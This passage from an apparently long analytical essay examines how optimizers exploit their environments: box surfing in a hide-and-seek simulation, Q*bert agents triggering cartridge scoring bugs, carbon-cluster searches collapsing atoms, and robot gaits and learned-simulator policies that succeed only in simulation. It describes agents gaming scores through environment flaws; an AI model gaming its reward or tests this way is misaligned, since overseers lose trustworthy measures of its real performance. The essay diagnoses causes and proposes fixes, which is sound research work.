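The tests for separating causes therefore point to a modelling approximation. The time step does not appear in the force balance, so shrinking it would not stop the surfing. The engine also appears to apply the force correctly. Another physics engine given the same force and rigid link should produce the same motion. The approximation is in the task the researchers built, not in MuJoCo's equations for contact or motion.

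Whether surfing would work in reality depends on what the sphere represents. A robot with a propeller could ride a box this way because it would push against the air, but a robot with legs or driven wheels could not.

### Bug or modelling choice

Dharna and colleagues say that box surfing exploits a bug in the physics simulator. Yet the researchers they quote attribute it to the agents' "actuation mechanism", the way agents exert force. Dharna and colleagues added "[in MuJoCo]" to that quotation, which makes a choice about the task look like a property of the engine. *Ready or Not*, a newsletter article, also describes the agents as hacking the game world's physics.

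Baker and colleagues list box surfing and running away as examples of agents exploiting the environment's design and mention inaccuracies in the physics simulation separately, a distinction that is unclear in these accounts.

Box surfing can still reasonably be called a "bug" in the loose sense, because the researchers did not expect it. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies, and Quanta Magazine reported that the team did not anticipate box surfing. Dharna and colleagues also have a different purpose, which is to separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, and box surfing clearly belongs in the second group. They introduce the case by referring more broadly to weaknesses in the simulator's "physics setup and implementation", and the setup can include how agents move.

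But surprise is poor evidence of an implementation bug, because people who choose a simple rule often fail to foresee all its consequences. The rule here is that an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the program follows it.

Another rule might support the view that box surfing is a bug. Baker and colleagues write that agents can grab only objects in front of them and within a small radius. A box underfoot does not seem to be in front of the agent standing on it, but an agent standing near one edge and facing the middle of the box might pass a test that ignores height. If the designers meant the rule to exclude boxes underfoot, such a test would be an implementation bug in the task code, not in MuJoCo.

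The researchers had mixed views of surfing. They present it as one of six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy, but in their discussion they list it among behaviours that future environments should avoid. They fixed the endless running but left surfing in the published game, which suggests that they tolerated it, but not that they had designed it.

Several changes would have prevented box surfing. Applying an opposite force to whatever the agent stands on would correct the physics. Preventing agents from grabbing a box they are standing on would stop the surfing without correcting the force. Letting agents propel themselves only while they touch the floor would also work, but it would stop them from propelling themselves up ramps, which the researchers wanted them to be able to do.

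Baker and colleagues released the environment's code, so anyone can check whether the fault lies in the task or the engine. One could measure how fast a surfing box accelerates and compare the result with the acceleration predicted by the force balance. If they match, the surfing can be explained without a bug in MuJoCo. If the box accelerates faster than predicted, the link or the contacts are adding energy, which would support the view that the simulator is at fault. A more direct test would be to add the missing opposite force and rerun the environment, which should stop the surfing if the missing force is the cause.

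The code cannot show what the designers intended. The paper's description of the move action matches the program, but the designers wrote it after the seekers had started to surf, so it may describe what the program turned out to do. A design note or code comment from before the discovery would be better evidence. Box surfing would be a modelling approximation in the task if that record specified a force that acts everywhere, but if it specified that agents need something to push against, the missing check would be an implementation bug. Without such a record, modelling approximation is the better-supported label, because the known facts can be explained without assuming that the program departed from its design.

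## The Q*bert scoring bug

In 2018, researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved agents to play Q*bert, a 1983 cartridge for the Atari 2600 home console. The agents found two ways of scoring that contradict the game's manual, which records much of what the designers intended. The evidence points to faults in the cartridge, although many people blamed the emulator that ran the game.

### Cubes, points and lives

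The player moves a character around a pyramid of cubes. A cube changes colour when the character lands on it, and the round ends when every cube has the target colour. A snake called Coily chases the character, who can escape on flying discs beside the pyramid. If the character boards a disc just as Coily closes in, Coily leaps after the character and falls.

According to the instruction manual for Parker Brothers' _Q*bert_ (1983), a player earns 25 points for each cube, 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid and 3,100 for each completed round. The player starts with four lives and loses one by hopping off the edge. The player gains an extra life after the first five rounds and another after every four rounds after that.

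According to Arcade History's _Q*bert_ page, the pyramid on this cartridge has six rows, so it contains 21 cubes. The first round is therefore worth 525 points for the cubes and 3,100 for finishing. Most of the points come from finishing rounds, so the score would be a reasonable measure of skill if the game worked as its manual describes.

### An evolution strategy from the 1970s

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether a very simple evolutionary algorithm could match a more specialized one from OpenAI. Their policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million trainable parameters. The network received the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and chose a joystick action once every four frames.

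Training repeated four steps:

1. Make 798 offspring by adding random noise to every parameter of the current network.
2. Let each offspring play one game.
3. Rank the offspring by score and keep the best 50.
4. Change the current network by a weighted average of the noise in those 50.

The weight of the offspring in place i is proportional to

ln(50.5) − ln(i)

The weights, scaled to add up to one, give the best offspring 8.2%, the tenth 3.4% and the fiftieth 0.02%. They depend only on rank, so an offspring that happens to score a million points moves the network no further than one that finishes first by 25 points. The network learns an exploit only if offspring keep finding it.

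Each game had three training runs, and each run lasted ten hours on 400 processors. Of these processors, 399 tested two offspring each, and the last one tested the current network. A playthrough continued after a lost life and could last up to 25,000 decisions, or 100,000 frames, which is about 28 minutes at the console's 60 frames per second.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also left the rewards at their original sizes. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes cut every reward down to one point, which would have made luring Coily off the pyramid worth no more than colouring a cube.

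### Deaths that cost nothing

In the first exploit, the agent collects some points and then stops working on the pyramid. It waits until Coily is right next to it and jumps off the edge. Coily follows and dies, the agent scores, and the cycle starts again.

Two accounts disagree about why the agent can keep doing this. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points for a new one by killing Coily. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, later wrote that a known bug keeps the game from counting the fall as a lost life.

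The manual supports the later account. Extra lives come from completed rounds, not from points, and an agent that stays on the first pyramid never completes a round. If the agent lost a life on every jump, the game would end after four jumps. But the agent kept jumping until the time limit.

Players had known about a similar trick for years. In 2006, Ze_ro ran a high-score contest on AtariAge, a forum for Atari players, and banned the "top-jumping bug" (*HSC Season 4 Week 3 Qbert*). A player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the upper right, with Coily close behind, gets the 500 points and keeps the life. One contestant objected that this could not produce unlimited points, but another tried it and found that it could. Atari Compendium, a catalogue of game secrets and bugs, lists this trick separately from the agent's version, in which the player jumps left off the left-hand cube just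 below the top.

The fault in both versions lies in the game, since the manual states that a character who hops off the pyramid loses a life. Nobody seems to have published what in the code causes this. Coily's death and the character's death may interfere with each other when they happen almost together.

### A round that does not end

The second exploit earns far more points. The agent completes the first pyramid and then hops around, apparently at random. The game should move on to the next round, but the cubes keep blinking and the score climbs to close to a million by the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened.

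Lehman and colleagues add that the game's counter only goes up to 99,999 and rolled over many times. The test software's recorded score did not roll over, since otherwise the agent could not have reached a million.

Only one of the three training runs ended with a policy that could do this. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested each policy in 30 games and reported the mean and standard deviation. They ranked the runs separately at each point in time, so a row in this table does not necessarily follow a single run:

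| Rank of run | After about 2 hours | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Middle | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Lowest | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

The zeros are possible because the researchers used the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of emulated Atari games. It is fully deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result, as Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* To create some variety, Chrabaszcz and colleagues made the agent wait for a random number of decisions, up to 30, at the start of each game, but this evidently made no difference to the early policies' scores.

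It made an enormous difference to the policy with the glitch. In 22 of its 30 games the score was low, and the mean of 263,242 describes none of the games. Suppose the low games scored 5,000 each. The other eight must then have averaged about 973,400:

(22 × 5,000 + 8 × 973,400) / 30 = 263,240

These two groups alone would give a standard deviation of 428,000 with the population formula or 436,000 with the sample formula. The published figure is 433,050, so nearly all of the spread comes from whether the glitch started rather than how well the agent otherwise played.

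Training could select for the glitch despite this unreliability because each offspring's score came from one game. An offspring that could trigger the glitch one time in four still ranked at the top whenever it succeeded. If even a tenth of the 798 offspring had triggered it in the same round of training, they would have taken all 50 places.

### How much of a record it was

According to Lehman and colleagues, the exploit raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. But *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) had reported 572,510 for a reinforcement learning agent four months earlier. The 24,000 figure probably comes from an older method, which scored 23,784 in that paper's comparison.

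The 2017 agent may also have used a bug. At 3,625 points a round, its score equals nearly 160 rounds. Toromanoff and colleagues report that most recent work at the time limited games to 30 minutes. Under that limit, the agent would have had about 11 seconds per round for at least 20 hops and the end-of-round bonus. Points for luring Coily would reduce the number of rounds needed, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

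People had scored more than either agent. The 2006 contest page lists a record of 2,161,000 at the same difficulty setting, though human records on Atari games typically took hours of play. The glitch adds about 580 points a second, so it would pass that record in a little over an hour.

### Suspicion falls on the emulator

When the news came out, many readers assumed the emulator was at fault. Commenters under Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs in the Code* (2018) blamed the emulator or a bad port, and one of them argued that people had played the cartridge extensively without seeing anything like it. A participant in an AtariAge thread started by LS650 (2018) also thought faulty emulation was more likely.

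This was a sensible guess, because the Arcade Learning Environment has faults of its own. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the game BattleZone consistently got stuck, which they attributed to the emulator. Even 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game. In the environment's version of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent on its last life cannot reach the next level. *First return, then explore*, a 2020 paper on a search algorithm, reports that the original game does not have this restriction.

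An emulator runs the code from the old cartridge and imitates only the console. Press coverage added to the confusion by suggesting that the game itself was different. BBC News' _AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game_ stated that the researchers had used an updated version, and the report quoted on Slashdot mentioned desktop ports. In a second AtariAge thread, started by mckafka99 (2018), a participant identified the researchers' emulator as an old version of Stella, a widely used program for Atari 2600 games.

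BBC News also asked Warren Davis, who had worked on the original arcade game. Davis thought the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and doubted that the arcade version would show it. His doubt does not implicate the emulator, because the arcade machine and the Atari cartridge run different programs, and a fault in either the cartridge or the emulator would be absent from the arcade machine. Arcade History credits the cartridge to another programmer, Dave Hampton, whose version has one row fewer and lacks several enemies. Davis told the BBC that he had never worked with the cartridge's code.

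### The glitch on a real console

The important comparison is with the original console, and an early attempt at it failed. On 1 March 2018, a player in mckafka99's thread reported being unable to move after completing the level and wondered about an emulator bug.

On 28 March another player, gsampson35, announced success. On 2 April gsampson35 explained the method and mentioned a video of the glitch on a console at home. A player follows the agent's route through the first pyramid, pauses for a split second when the level ends, and then moves. The character can reach only the bottom two rows.

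Atari Compendium has further details, partly from the same player. Someone who copies the agent's moves without the pause gets an empty pyramid for a while, but then a red Coily appears and the next round begins normally. This happens on a real cartridge and in Stella. The character can climb higher by jumping when its cube is blue. Hopping onto the remaining disc returns the game to normal, but reaching the top of the pyramid brings a black Coily, garbled graphics and a reset.

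The emulator and the cartridge fail in the same way when the player skips the pause. This is especially good evidence that the bug is in the game itself, because we would not expect a separate emulator error that happened to resemble the cartridge's fault to produce the same failure.

Two other players remembered the glitch. One had seen it once on real hardware but didn't know how it started. The other remembered it happening often enough to be sure it was a bug in the game, and always when Coily was still on the board and the player had moved the joystick during the end-of-round bonus. Lehman and colleagues call the bug previously unknown, which is fair if they mean that nobody had documented it. The BBC's statement that no human player is believed to have uncovered the agent's tricks is harder to defend.

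All of this evidence comes from hobbyists, and a memory from the 1980s is weak evidence. But the 2018 reproduction came with instructions that anyone with a cartridge can follow. The evidence for a fault in the game is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of how the ramp went through the wall in hide-and-seek, because nobody reported testing one.

The failed attempts also show that replay results need careful interpretation. TASVideos, a site for speedruns built from recorded button presses, tries to exclude runs that rely on emulator errors. In a discussion of another Atari 2600 game, an emulator developer noted that a run stopped working on its first level after the emulator's timing improved. As with a robot's recorded actions, the presses may have come at the wrong moments, so the failure does not prove that the run's tricks were emulator errors. A tester who replayed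 the Q*bert agent's moves slightly too early and stopped after seeing the red Coily would have wrongly concluded that the bug was not in the cartridge.

### A countdown that may never reach zero

The console test shows that the fault is in the cartridge but doesn't show which instructions cause it. In July 2020 a participant called ChildOfCv proposed an explanation in LS650's thread. It concerns one byte of the console's memory, at address $D0 (the dollar sign marks a hexadecimal number).

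According to ChildOfCv, the byte at $D0 holds the countdown for the end-of-round bonus. The game stores a list of horizontal positions for objects on the pyramid directly before it, one for each row from the second down. If each position takes one byte, rows two to six occupy $CB to $CF. The pyramid has no seventh row, but if the game stored a position for one, it would overwrite the countdown.

Coily could get to this nonexistent row through a second bug. The game counts down through a cycle of 14 numbered animation states for Coily. At state 7 it chooses Coily's next cube as a target by comparing Coily's position with that of the player's character, and at state 0 it moves Coily there. When a round ends, the game sets the number to 32, which freezes Coily for a while. If this happens after the game has chosen a target but before Coily moves, the count passes through 7 again and the game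 moves the target a second time, so Coily travels two cubes at once.

In the agent's game, the round ended with the character on the bottom row and Coily just above. The first choice would send Coily from row five to row six, and the second from row six to row seven. From then on, the game would keep overwriting the countdown with Coily's horizontal position. The countdown would never reach zero, so the round would never end and the game would keep awarding the bonus.

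This theory fits the missing enemy, the endless points and the player's memory that Coily was always on the board when the glitch began. It might also explain the pause, because the second choice depends on where the character is standing at that moment, so an early jump could send Coily somewhere else. It does not obviously explain the red and black Coilys or why a disc restores the game.

ChildOfCv called this explanation just a theory and had not yet reproduced the glitch on a system that shows the contents of memory. No published disassembly (a translation of the cartridge's machine code into readable instructions) appears to have settled the matter since. The code is available, and Fry's *distellamap* presents it as a picture.

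The theory would be easy to test by triggering the glitch in an emulator and watching $D0 with a memory viewer. If the theory is right, the value should jump back up every time it starts to fall, and forcing it to zero should end the round. The scores can also be used for a rougher check. A total near 970,000 over 100,000 frames is about ten points per frame. If those points come from the normal bonus continuing to pay out, the usual 3,100-point bonus should take about five seconds.

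Under this theory, the mistake would be an array overrun, a common error in which a program writes past the end of a list. The bug is in the game, not the emulator, so it counts here as a fault in the simulated program.

### Why a faithful emulator does not help

A proof that the emulator matches the console for every cartridge and every sequence of button presses would rule out errors like the one Toromanoff and colleagues suspect in BattleZone. But it would also guarantee that both Q*bert exploits work. A less faithful emulator might have prevented the second exploit, for example by stopping the program when it wrote to the wrong byte.

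The remedy therefore has to be in the game or in the code that scores it. If ChildOfCv is right, a check that Coily's row is never greater than six would fix the game, but scores on the edited cartridge would no longer be comparable with scores on the original. A less intrusive remedy is to change the test software so that it stops counting points when a completed pyramid stays on the screen for more than, say, ten seconds. This would work whatever the cause of the bug.

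General rules for testing agents offer less protection. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the time limit on games and ending a game only after five minutes without reward or, in practice, after 100 hours. The five-minute rule handles games that hang, but it would never apply to the Q*bert glitch, which awards points continuously. An agent could collect about 210 million points in 100 hours.

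Another of their rules, taken from earlier work, makes the software repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of 25%. This hurts agents that have memorized exact sequences of moves, and it would probably have prevented a policy that a short wait at the start could disrupt in 22 of 30 games from exploiting the bug. It would not stop a policy that had learned to watch for the right moment, as gsampson35 did with a joystick.

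Testing a game thoroughly before using it as a benchmark is also difficult. The second exploit was still undocumented after decades of human play, and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a search algorithm found an undocumented scoring bug in another game, Montezuma's Revenge.

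## Carbon clusters and walking robots: errors in the model itself

The Q*bert agents exploited a program that doesn't behave as its manual describes. A search can also go wrong when the code works as intended, because the equations fail for some of the candidates it tries. This probably happened to William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, who worked with physicists on clusters of carbon atoms.

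### Every atom at one point

Lehman and colleagues, who include Punch, report that the group wanted to find new low-energy structures similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. Low-energy structures are stable, so minimizing energy can help find molecules worth trying to make. An evolutionary algorithm scored candidates using the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms. The algorithm reached very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point.

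Lehman and colleagues do not give the formula, but a toy version with two atoms shows how this can happen. Let r be the distance between the atoms, measured in units of the correct bond length, and suppose the model contains only attraction:

energy = −2/r⁶

Moving the atoms closer always lowers this energy, so the search runs towards a distance of zero. Real atoms repel each other strongly at short range. The Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula, adds a term for this:

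energy = 1/r¹² − 2/r⁶

The slope of this curve, −12/r¹³ + 12/r⁷, is zero only at r = 1. The energy is −1 there and rises on both sides, so a search now returns a bond of the correct length.

A well-vetted model would hardly omit repulsion altogether, but its repulsion could still be too weak at very short distances. The Buckingham potential, another standard formula, has an exponential repulsion that stays finite even when the atoms meet:

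energy = e^(12(1 − r)) − 2/r⁶

| Distance | Attraction only | Exponential repulsion | 1/r¹² repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.8 | −7.6 | +3.4 | +6.9 |
| 0.5 | −128 | +275 | +3,968 |
| 0.25 | −8,192 | −89 | +16.8 million |
| 0.1 | −2 million | −1.95 million | +10^12 |

With exponential repulsion, the energy climbs to about 1,700 times the strength of a bond before it collapses. Atoms in an ordinary molecular simulation move along continuous paths and would never get over that barrier. An evolutionary algorithm can bypass it because a mutation can move an atom anywhere in a single step. Physicists could therefore use such a formula for years without trouble and see it fail as soon as they used it in an evolutionary search.

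The reward for collapsing grows with the number of atoms. A cluster of 60 atoms contains 1,770 pairs, and stacking all the atoms brings every pair to its lowest energy at once. In the 60-atom buckyball, only 90 pairs are bonded.

When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team responded that the physics model should have covered that case. Punch's team had the better argument, because the algorithm had no information about physics beyond the model. The most likely cause is a modelling approximation rather than imprecise arithmetic, since more precision would only bring the atoms closer together. A coding mistake is possible, but the physicists would probably have noticed one that affected ordinary distances when they vetted the model.

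They patched the model to prevent atoms from sharing a point and ran the search again. The new search found more structures with very low energies, and these violated a different physical law, which Lehman and colleagues do not name. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

The toy formulas suggest two ways a patch like this can fail. If the physicists had kept the attraction-only formula and rejected pairs closer than half a bond length, the search would have pushed atoms to that limit, where a pair is worth −128 instead of −1. The Lennard-Jones formula would prevent this, but it rewards every neighbour, whereas a carbon atom bonds with at most four. The best clusters would therefore pack up to twelve atoms around each inner one.

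Lehman and colleagues describe this case alongside a lens system, evolved by Gagné and colleagues, that performed twice as well as two earlier designs but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. They call both problems under-constrained. But the lens case had a misstated objective, since light would pass through the thick lens as calculated if anyone could make it, whereas no manufacturing technique would make the carbon cluster possible.

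### Testing gaits on a real robot

The physicists could tell without measuring anything that carbon atoms cannot share a point. A gait that depends on an error in the model is harder to recognize, and the most direct test is to run the gait on a robot. Roboticists use the term "reality gap" for the difference between performance in simulation and performance on the real machine.

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a transferability function, which uses a description of a candidate behaviour to predict how well the simulation matches reality. The optimizer can then favour gaits that the simulator is likely to model accurately over gaits that only score well in simulation. Suppose one gait covers 2 metres in simulation but resembles gaits that failed on the robot, while another covers 1.5 metres and resembles gaits that worked. The second is the better choice,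 even if nobody knows which of the simulator's equations is wrong for the first. However, the predictions are least reliable for behaviours unlike any tested on the robot, and an optimizer may well produce such behaviours.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) looked for the faulty equations in their simulator. In *Sim-to-Real*, they trained controllers for the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. They took a robot apart, weighed and measured its parts, and entered the results in the simulator. The simulator still had two serious errors, one in its model of the motors and one in its timing.

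The Bullet physics engine chose each motor's force so that its angle and speed would be right at the end of the time step. A real motor controller has only the present angle and speed, so settings that are stable in the simulator can make a real motor oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced Bullet's method with the equations of an ideal electric motor. The real robot then often sank to the floor or failed to lift its feet, because a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises. Tan and colleagues replaced the linear relationship between current and torque with one that flattens at higher currents, and the simulated motor's motion then agreed with that of a real motor.

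Bullet also carried out commands and returned sensor readings instantly. On the real robot, the motor controllers had a delay of 3 milliseconds, and the computer that ran the policy typically had a delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds.

Even a short delay can turn a steadying reaction into a destabilizing one. Suppose a controller pulls a swinging leg back towards the middle like a spring, with an acceleration of −w²x, where x is the leg's position and w its angular frequency. If the controller uses a position that is T seconds old, it acts on roughly x − Tv, where v is the leg's speed. The acceleration becomes

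−w²(x − Tv) = −w²x + w²Tv

The last term pushes in the direction of motion, and without friction it multiplies the leg's energy by about e^(w²T) every second. Forward Euler gave the free spring the same growth, with the time step in place of the delay. At two cycles per second, the rhythm of the Minitaur's trot, a delay of 17 milliseconds multiplies the energy by about 15 every second. The motors supply this energy, so it is real, unlike the energy from forward Euler. A simulator without delay omits it and makes fast reactions look safer than they are.

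To measure the effect of these corrections, Tan and colleagues trained three groups of 100 trotting controllers, each group in a different way. They took the three controllers with the best simulated scores from each group and ran each one three times on the robot. This is a demanding test because choosing by simulated score favours controllers that benefit from the simulator's errors.

All the chosen controllers did well in simulation. Those trained in the original simulator did poorly on the robot, even with random pushes added during training. Controllers trained with the same pushes in the corrected simulator scored about as well on the robot as in simulation. When either correction, the motor model or the delay, was left out, the controllers did not work on the robot.

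### Fragile gaits and profitable ones

A gait can fail on the real robot even if the simulator's errors did not raise its score. When Tan and colleagues let the algorithm find its own gait in the original simulator, it learned a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. In the corrected simulator it learned to gallop, at 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot. Tan and colleagues suspect that Bullet's motors were overdamped, which would have limited agile motion. In the original simulator, the algorithm thus learned a gait that only looked stable and missed a much faster one that works on the robot.

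The slow walk is an exploit in the sense that it earned its score only because the simulated robot stayed upright. But it differs from the twitching of Sims's swimmers, which gained speed from an error. Every Minitaur gait ran without delay, and the slow walk may have scored best because the simulated motors were too sluggish for a better gait.

The experiments that varied what the policy could observe are better evidence of something like exploitation. Some policies received four numbers about the body's tilt and rotation, and others also received the eight motor angles. The extra information raised scores in simulation but lowered them on the robot. Tan and colleagues think that with more inputs, combinations of readings that were rare in training came up more often on the real robot. Whatever the mechanism, the policies with the extra inputs had learned to use details that helped only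 in the simulator.

Training across many slightly different simulators also narrowed the gap. Tan and colleagues varied the robot's mass by up to 20%, its inertia by up to 50% and its delay between 0 and 40 milliseconds. The resulting policies had lower average scores in simulated tests, but their scores varied less between tests. Combined with the four-number observations, this training gave the best results on the robot, and all nine runs stayed balanced for the full episode of about six seconds.

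The corrected simulator was still inexact. One trotting controller reached 0.50 m/s in simulation and 0.60 m/s on the robot, so the remaining errors made the controller look slower than it was. A researcher who checks only for policies that do worse in reality would miss an error like this.

### Motors, delay and contact

A later survey, *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), also calls motors a dominant source of modelling error, because a simulated motor can deliver whatever torque a policy commands. Another, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), describes idealized motors as a primary reason policies that appear stable in simulation often fail on hardware.

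Experiments on individual robots support this but also show how hard it is to remove all of the error. *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025) compares the joint motion of a real robot with three simulations. The first had no joint friction and took its masses from the design drawings. The second added measured friction and delay, and its motion was much closer to the real robot's. The third used a neural network trained on data from the robot's joints and came closer still, but some error remained.

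Motor errors and delay affect a joint's motion differently, so engineers can separate them without a walking test. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) drives a motor at different frequencies. Damping mainly determines how strongly the motor responds to slow commands, inertia determines how quickly the response weakens as commands get faster, and delay makes the motion lag. With the fitted values for damping and inertia, 0.0972 and 0.0162 in standard units, the two affect the response equally at 6 radians per second, or about one cycle per second. A delay of 3 milliseconds shifts the motion by 1 degree of a 360-degree cycle at that frequency and by 11 degrees at ten cycles per second. Engineers who tested only slow movements could therefore measure the damping well but would barely detect the delay.

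Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, fit a simulator to a real robot's movements. They hang the robot in the air, swing its legs for 20 to 60 seconds and record how the joints move. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusts each joint's inertia, damping, friction and angular offset, plus one delay for the whole robot, all together until the simulated legs move like the real ones. A robot with 12 joints has 49 such values. On ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg, the fitted delay was 7.5 milliseconds. Policies trained in the fitted simulators worked on the real robots even though the motor settings were not randomly varied during training.

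An optimizer that fits a simulator to recorded motion can compensate for one missing effect by changing the value of another, so a fitted parameter may not match the physical quantity it is named after. On a single motor with known weights attached, the fitted inertia was within 2 to 15% of the correct value. On one joint of a complete robot, it was about four times what the motor and its control software alone would account for. A close match to the recorded motion therefore does not prove that each equation in the simulator is right.

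Bjelonic and colleagues also describe how researchers sometimes mask modelling errors by changing the reward. When a policy fails on the robot, they add a penalty for the unwanted movement, retrain and repeat. As a result, many locomotion rewards have more than ten terms. Policies trained in the fitted simulators needed only four, for speed, energy, collisions and hard footfalls. A long list of penalties may therefore make a bad motor model look like a misstated objective.

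Sources agree less about contact with the ground. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) names inaccurate contact modelling as a key contributor to the gap. The 2024 survey cites a study in which Choi and colleagues simulated ground that gives way, from soft sand to hard asphalt. Their policies handled similar real ground better than policies trained with rigid contact.

Many of the experiments that measure motor errors exclude contact. Bjelonic and colleagues recorded legs in the air so that unmeasured ground forces would not distort the fit. Tan and colleagues found contact settings difficult to identify, so they varied the friction and left the rest at Bullet's defaults. Motor errors may rank first partly because engineers can measure them more easily. But the Minitaur trotted and galloped with those default contact settings, so contact errors cannot have been decisive on an ordinary floor,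 though they might be on sand.

### Simulators learned from data

Training a policy in a learned simulator can take less computation than training it in a physics engine, but the learned simulator's predictions may be wrong for any behaviour its training data do not cover.

In an early example from 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned simulator of a task from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the player must dodge them. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but the trick didn't work in the real game. Making the simulator's predictions more random reduced the problem, because the agent could no longer rely on the same mistake each time.

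*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a much more recent system, the Robotic World Model. This is a learned simulator of ANYmal D, a version of the robot that Bjelonic and colleagues used. It predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and commands, then uses that prediction as input for the next one. A second network predicts which feet touch the ground and whether the robot has fallen. Policies train on 100 predicted steps at a time, or two seconds of motion.

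Singh rebuilt the system from its published code and trained new copies on the recording released with it, which contains 200 seconds of walking. Singh then trained a policy in each simulator and tested its walking over 80 episodes in a MuJoCo model of the robot.

| Simulator used for training | Score inside the simulator | Episodes with a fall in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 2.07 | 10% |
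| Rebuilt copy 1 | 5.13 | 100% |
| Rebuilt copy 2 | 3.95 | 100% |
| Rebuilt copy 3 | 3.79 | 100% |

The policies with the highest scores inside their rebuilt simulators fell every time outside them. Inside, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes (about one) ended in a fall. The falls are a clearer sign of exploitation than the difference in scores, part of which may come from a penalty for uncertain predictions that the released model applies and the rebuilt copies do not.

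Much of this happened because the robot never falls in the recording, so the network that was supposed to predict falls had no examples to learn from. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. With no falls to end an episode, a policy could keep collecting reward for motion that would have made a real robot fall. The failed policies' states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded training data as those of a working policy that the system's creators had released.

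Penalizing uncertainty did not solve the problem. Singh rebuilt the simulator with five prediction heads and lowered a policy's score when the heads disagreed. One policy trained in this simulator stood still, and another fell in every episode.

More data did not solve the problem either. Singh generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo, including poor policies and random motion, and trained new simulators on them. In one, the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end its episodes after a single step. This policy exploited the objective rather than the predicted physics. Singh attributes some of the trouble to design mistakes, poor scaling and too little training, so the experiment leaves open whether more data can help.

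Singh trained the released model slightly further on MuJoCo data and saved 18 copies at different stages. All 18 predicted the robot's motion in MuJoCo better than the released model did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that could not walk. Dann and colleagues had argued that good average accuracy does not protect a learned simulator from exploitation, and here greater accuracy along the recorded paths accompanied worse policies.

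Singh got better results from a different check, which ran the creators' working policy inside each simulator and measured how well it followed its commands. The resulting ranking of the released model and its 18 copies was close to their ranking by how well their own policies walked, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The check requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have. It may also measure only how much a copy differs from the released model.

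The audit used no real robot, so MuJoCo's own approximations limit its conclusions. But the creators' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the same MuJoCo model, so the test was probably not too hard. The missing falls are best described as a modelling approximation, since running the network with more precision would not add them. This approximation came from what the recording left out, not from an equation someone chose.

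### Why the errors escape notice

The error in the carbon cluster is easy to see because atoms occupy the same place. A gait that depends on motors reacting instantly is harder to detect. The feet don't sink into the floor and the speed doesn't jump suddenly, so a reviewer who watches the video has little reason to suspect the motors. Collections of anecdotes include only cases that someone recognized, so a count of known cases by cause may undercount errors of this kind.

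Automatic checks for plausible motion have the same weakness. Singh tested whether a warning signal could detect when a learned simulator's prediction had become useless. The signal checked, among other things, whether the predicted joint angles changed at the rate implied by the predicted joint speeds, and it did hardly better than chance. A simulator can predict angles and speeds that agree perfectly with each other but describe a motion the robot would never make.

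Moving a policy to another physics engine may not reveal the error either, because many engines model motors as ideal and commands as instant. The remaining check is to measure the real system, which many studies never did. Tan and colleagues noted in 2018 that most of the recent work on learned locomotion trained and tested policies only in simulation. Tests on real robots have since become more common, and Bjelonic and colleagues used their method on more than ten robots.

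Comparing three training methods on the physical Minitaur took less than three minutes of walking, split into 27 runs of up to about six seconds each. Preparing the robot takes much longer, and a fall can damage it. A failed run also shows only that something in the simulation was wrong. Tan and colleagues had to test single motors and time individual signals to find out what.

For some popular tasks, no such test is possible. HalfCheetah's body exists only as a model file, so there is no physical leg strength or motor delay to measure. A researcher can check whether MuJoCo solves the model's equations correctly, but can't check the equations themselves against a real robot.

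## Counting the catalogued cases by cause

Most of the exploits described so far appear in at least one of three published catalogues. None was compiled to find out which kind of error optimizers exploit most often. Because writers cite the cases as examples of simulator bugs, this section counts how many involve one. In simulated physics, an implementation bug is the best-supported cause of about a quarter of the cases. The share of coding errors rises to nearly half if faults in games are included, but reasonable changes to the labels can raise or lower it substantially.

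### Who compiled the catalogues

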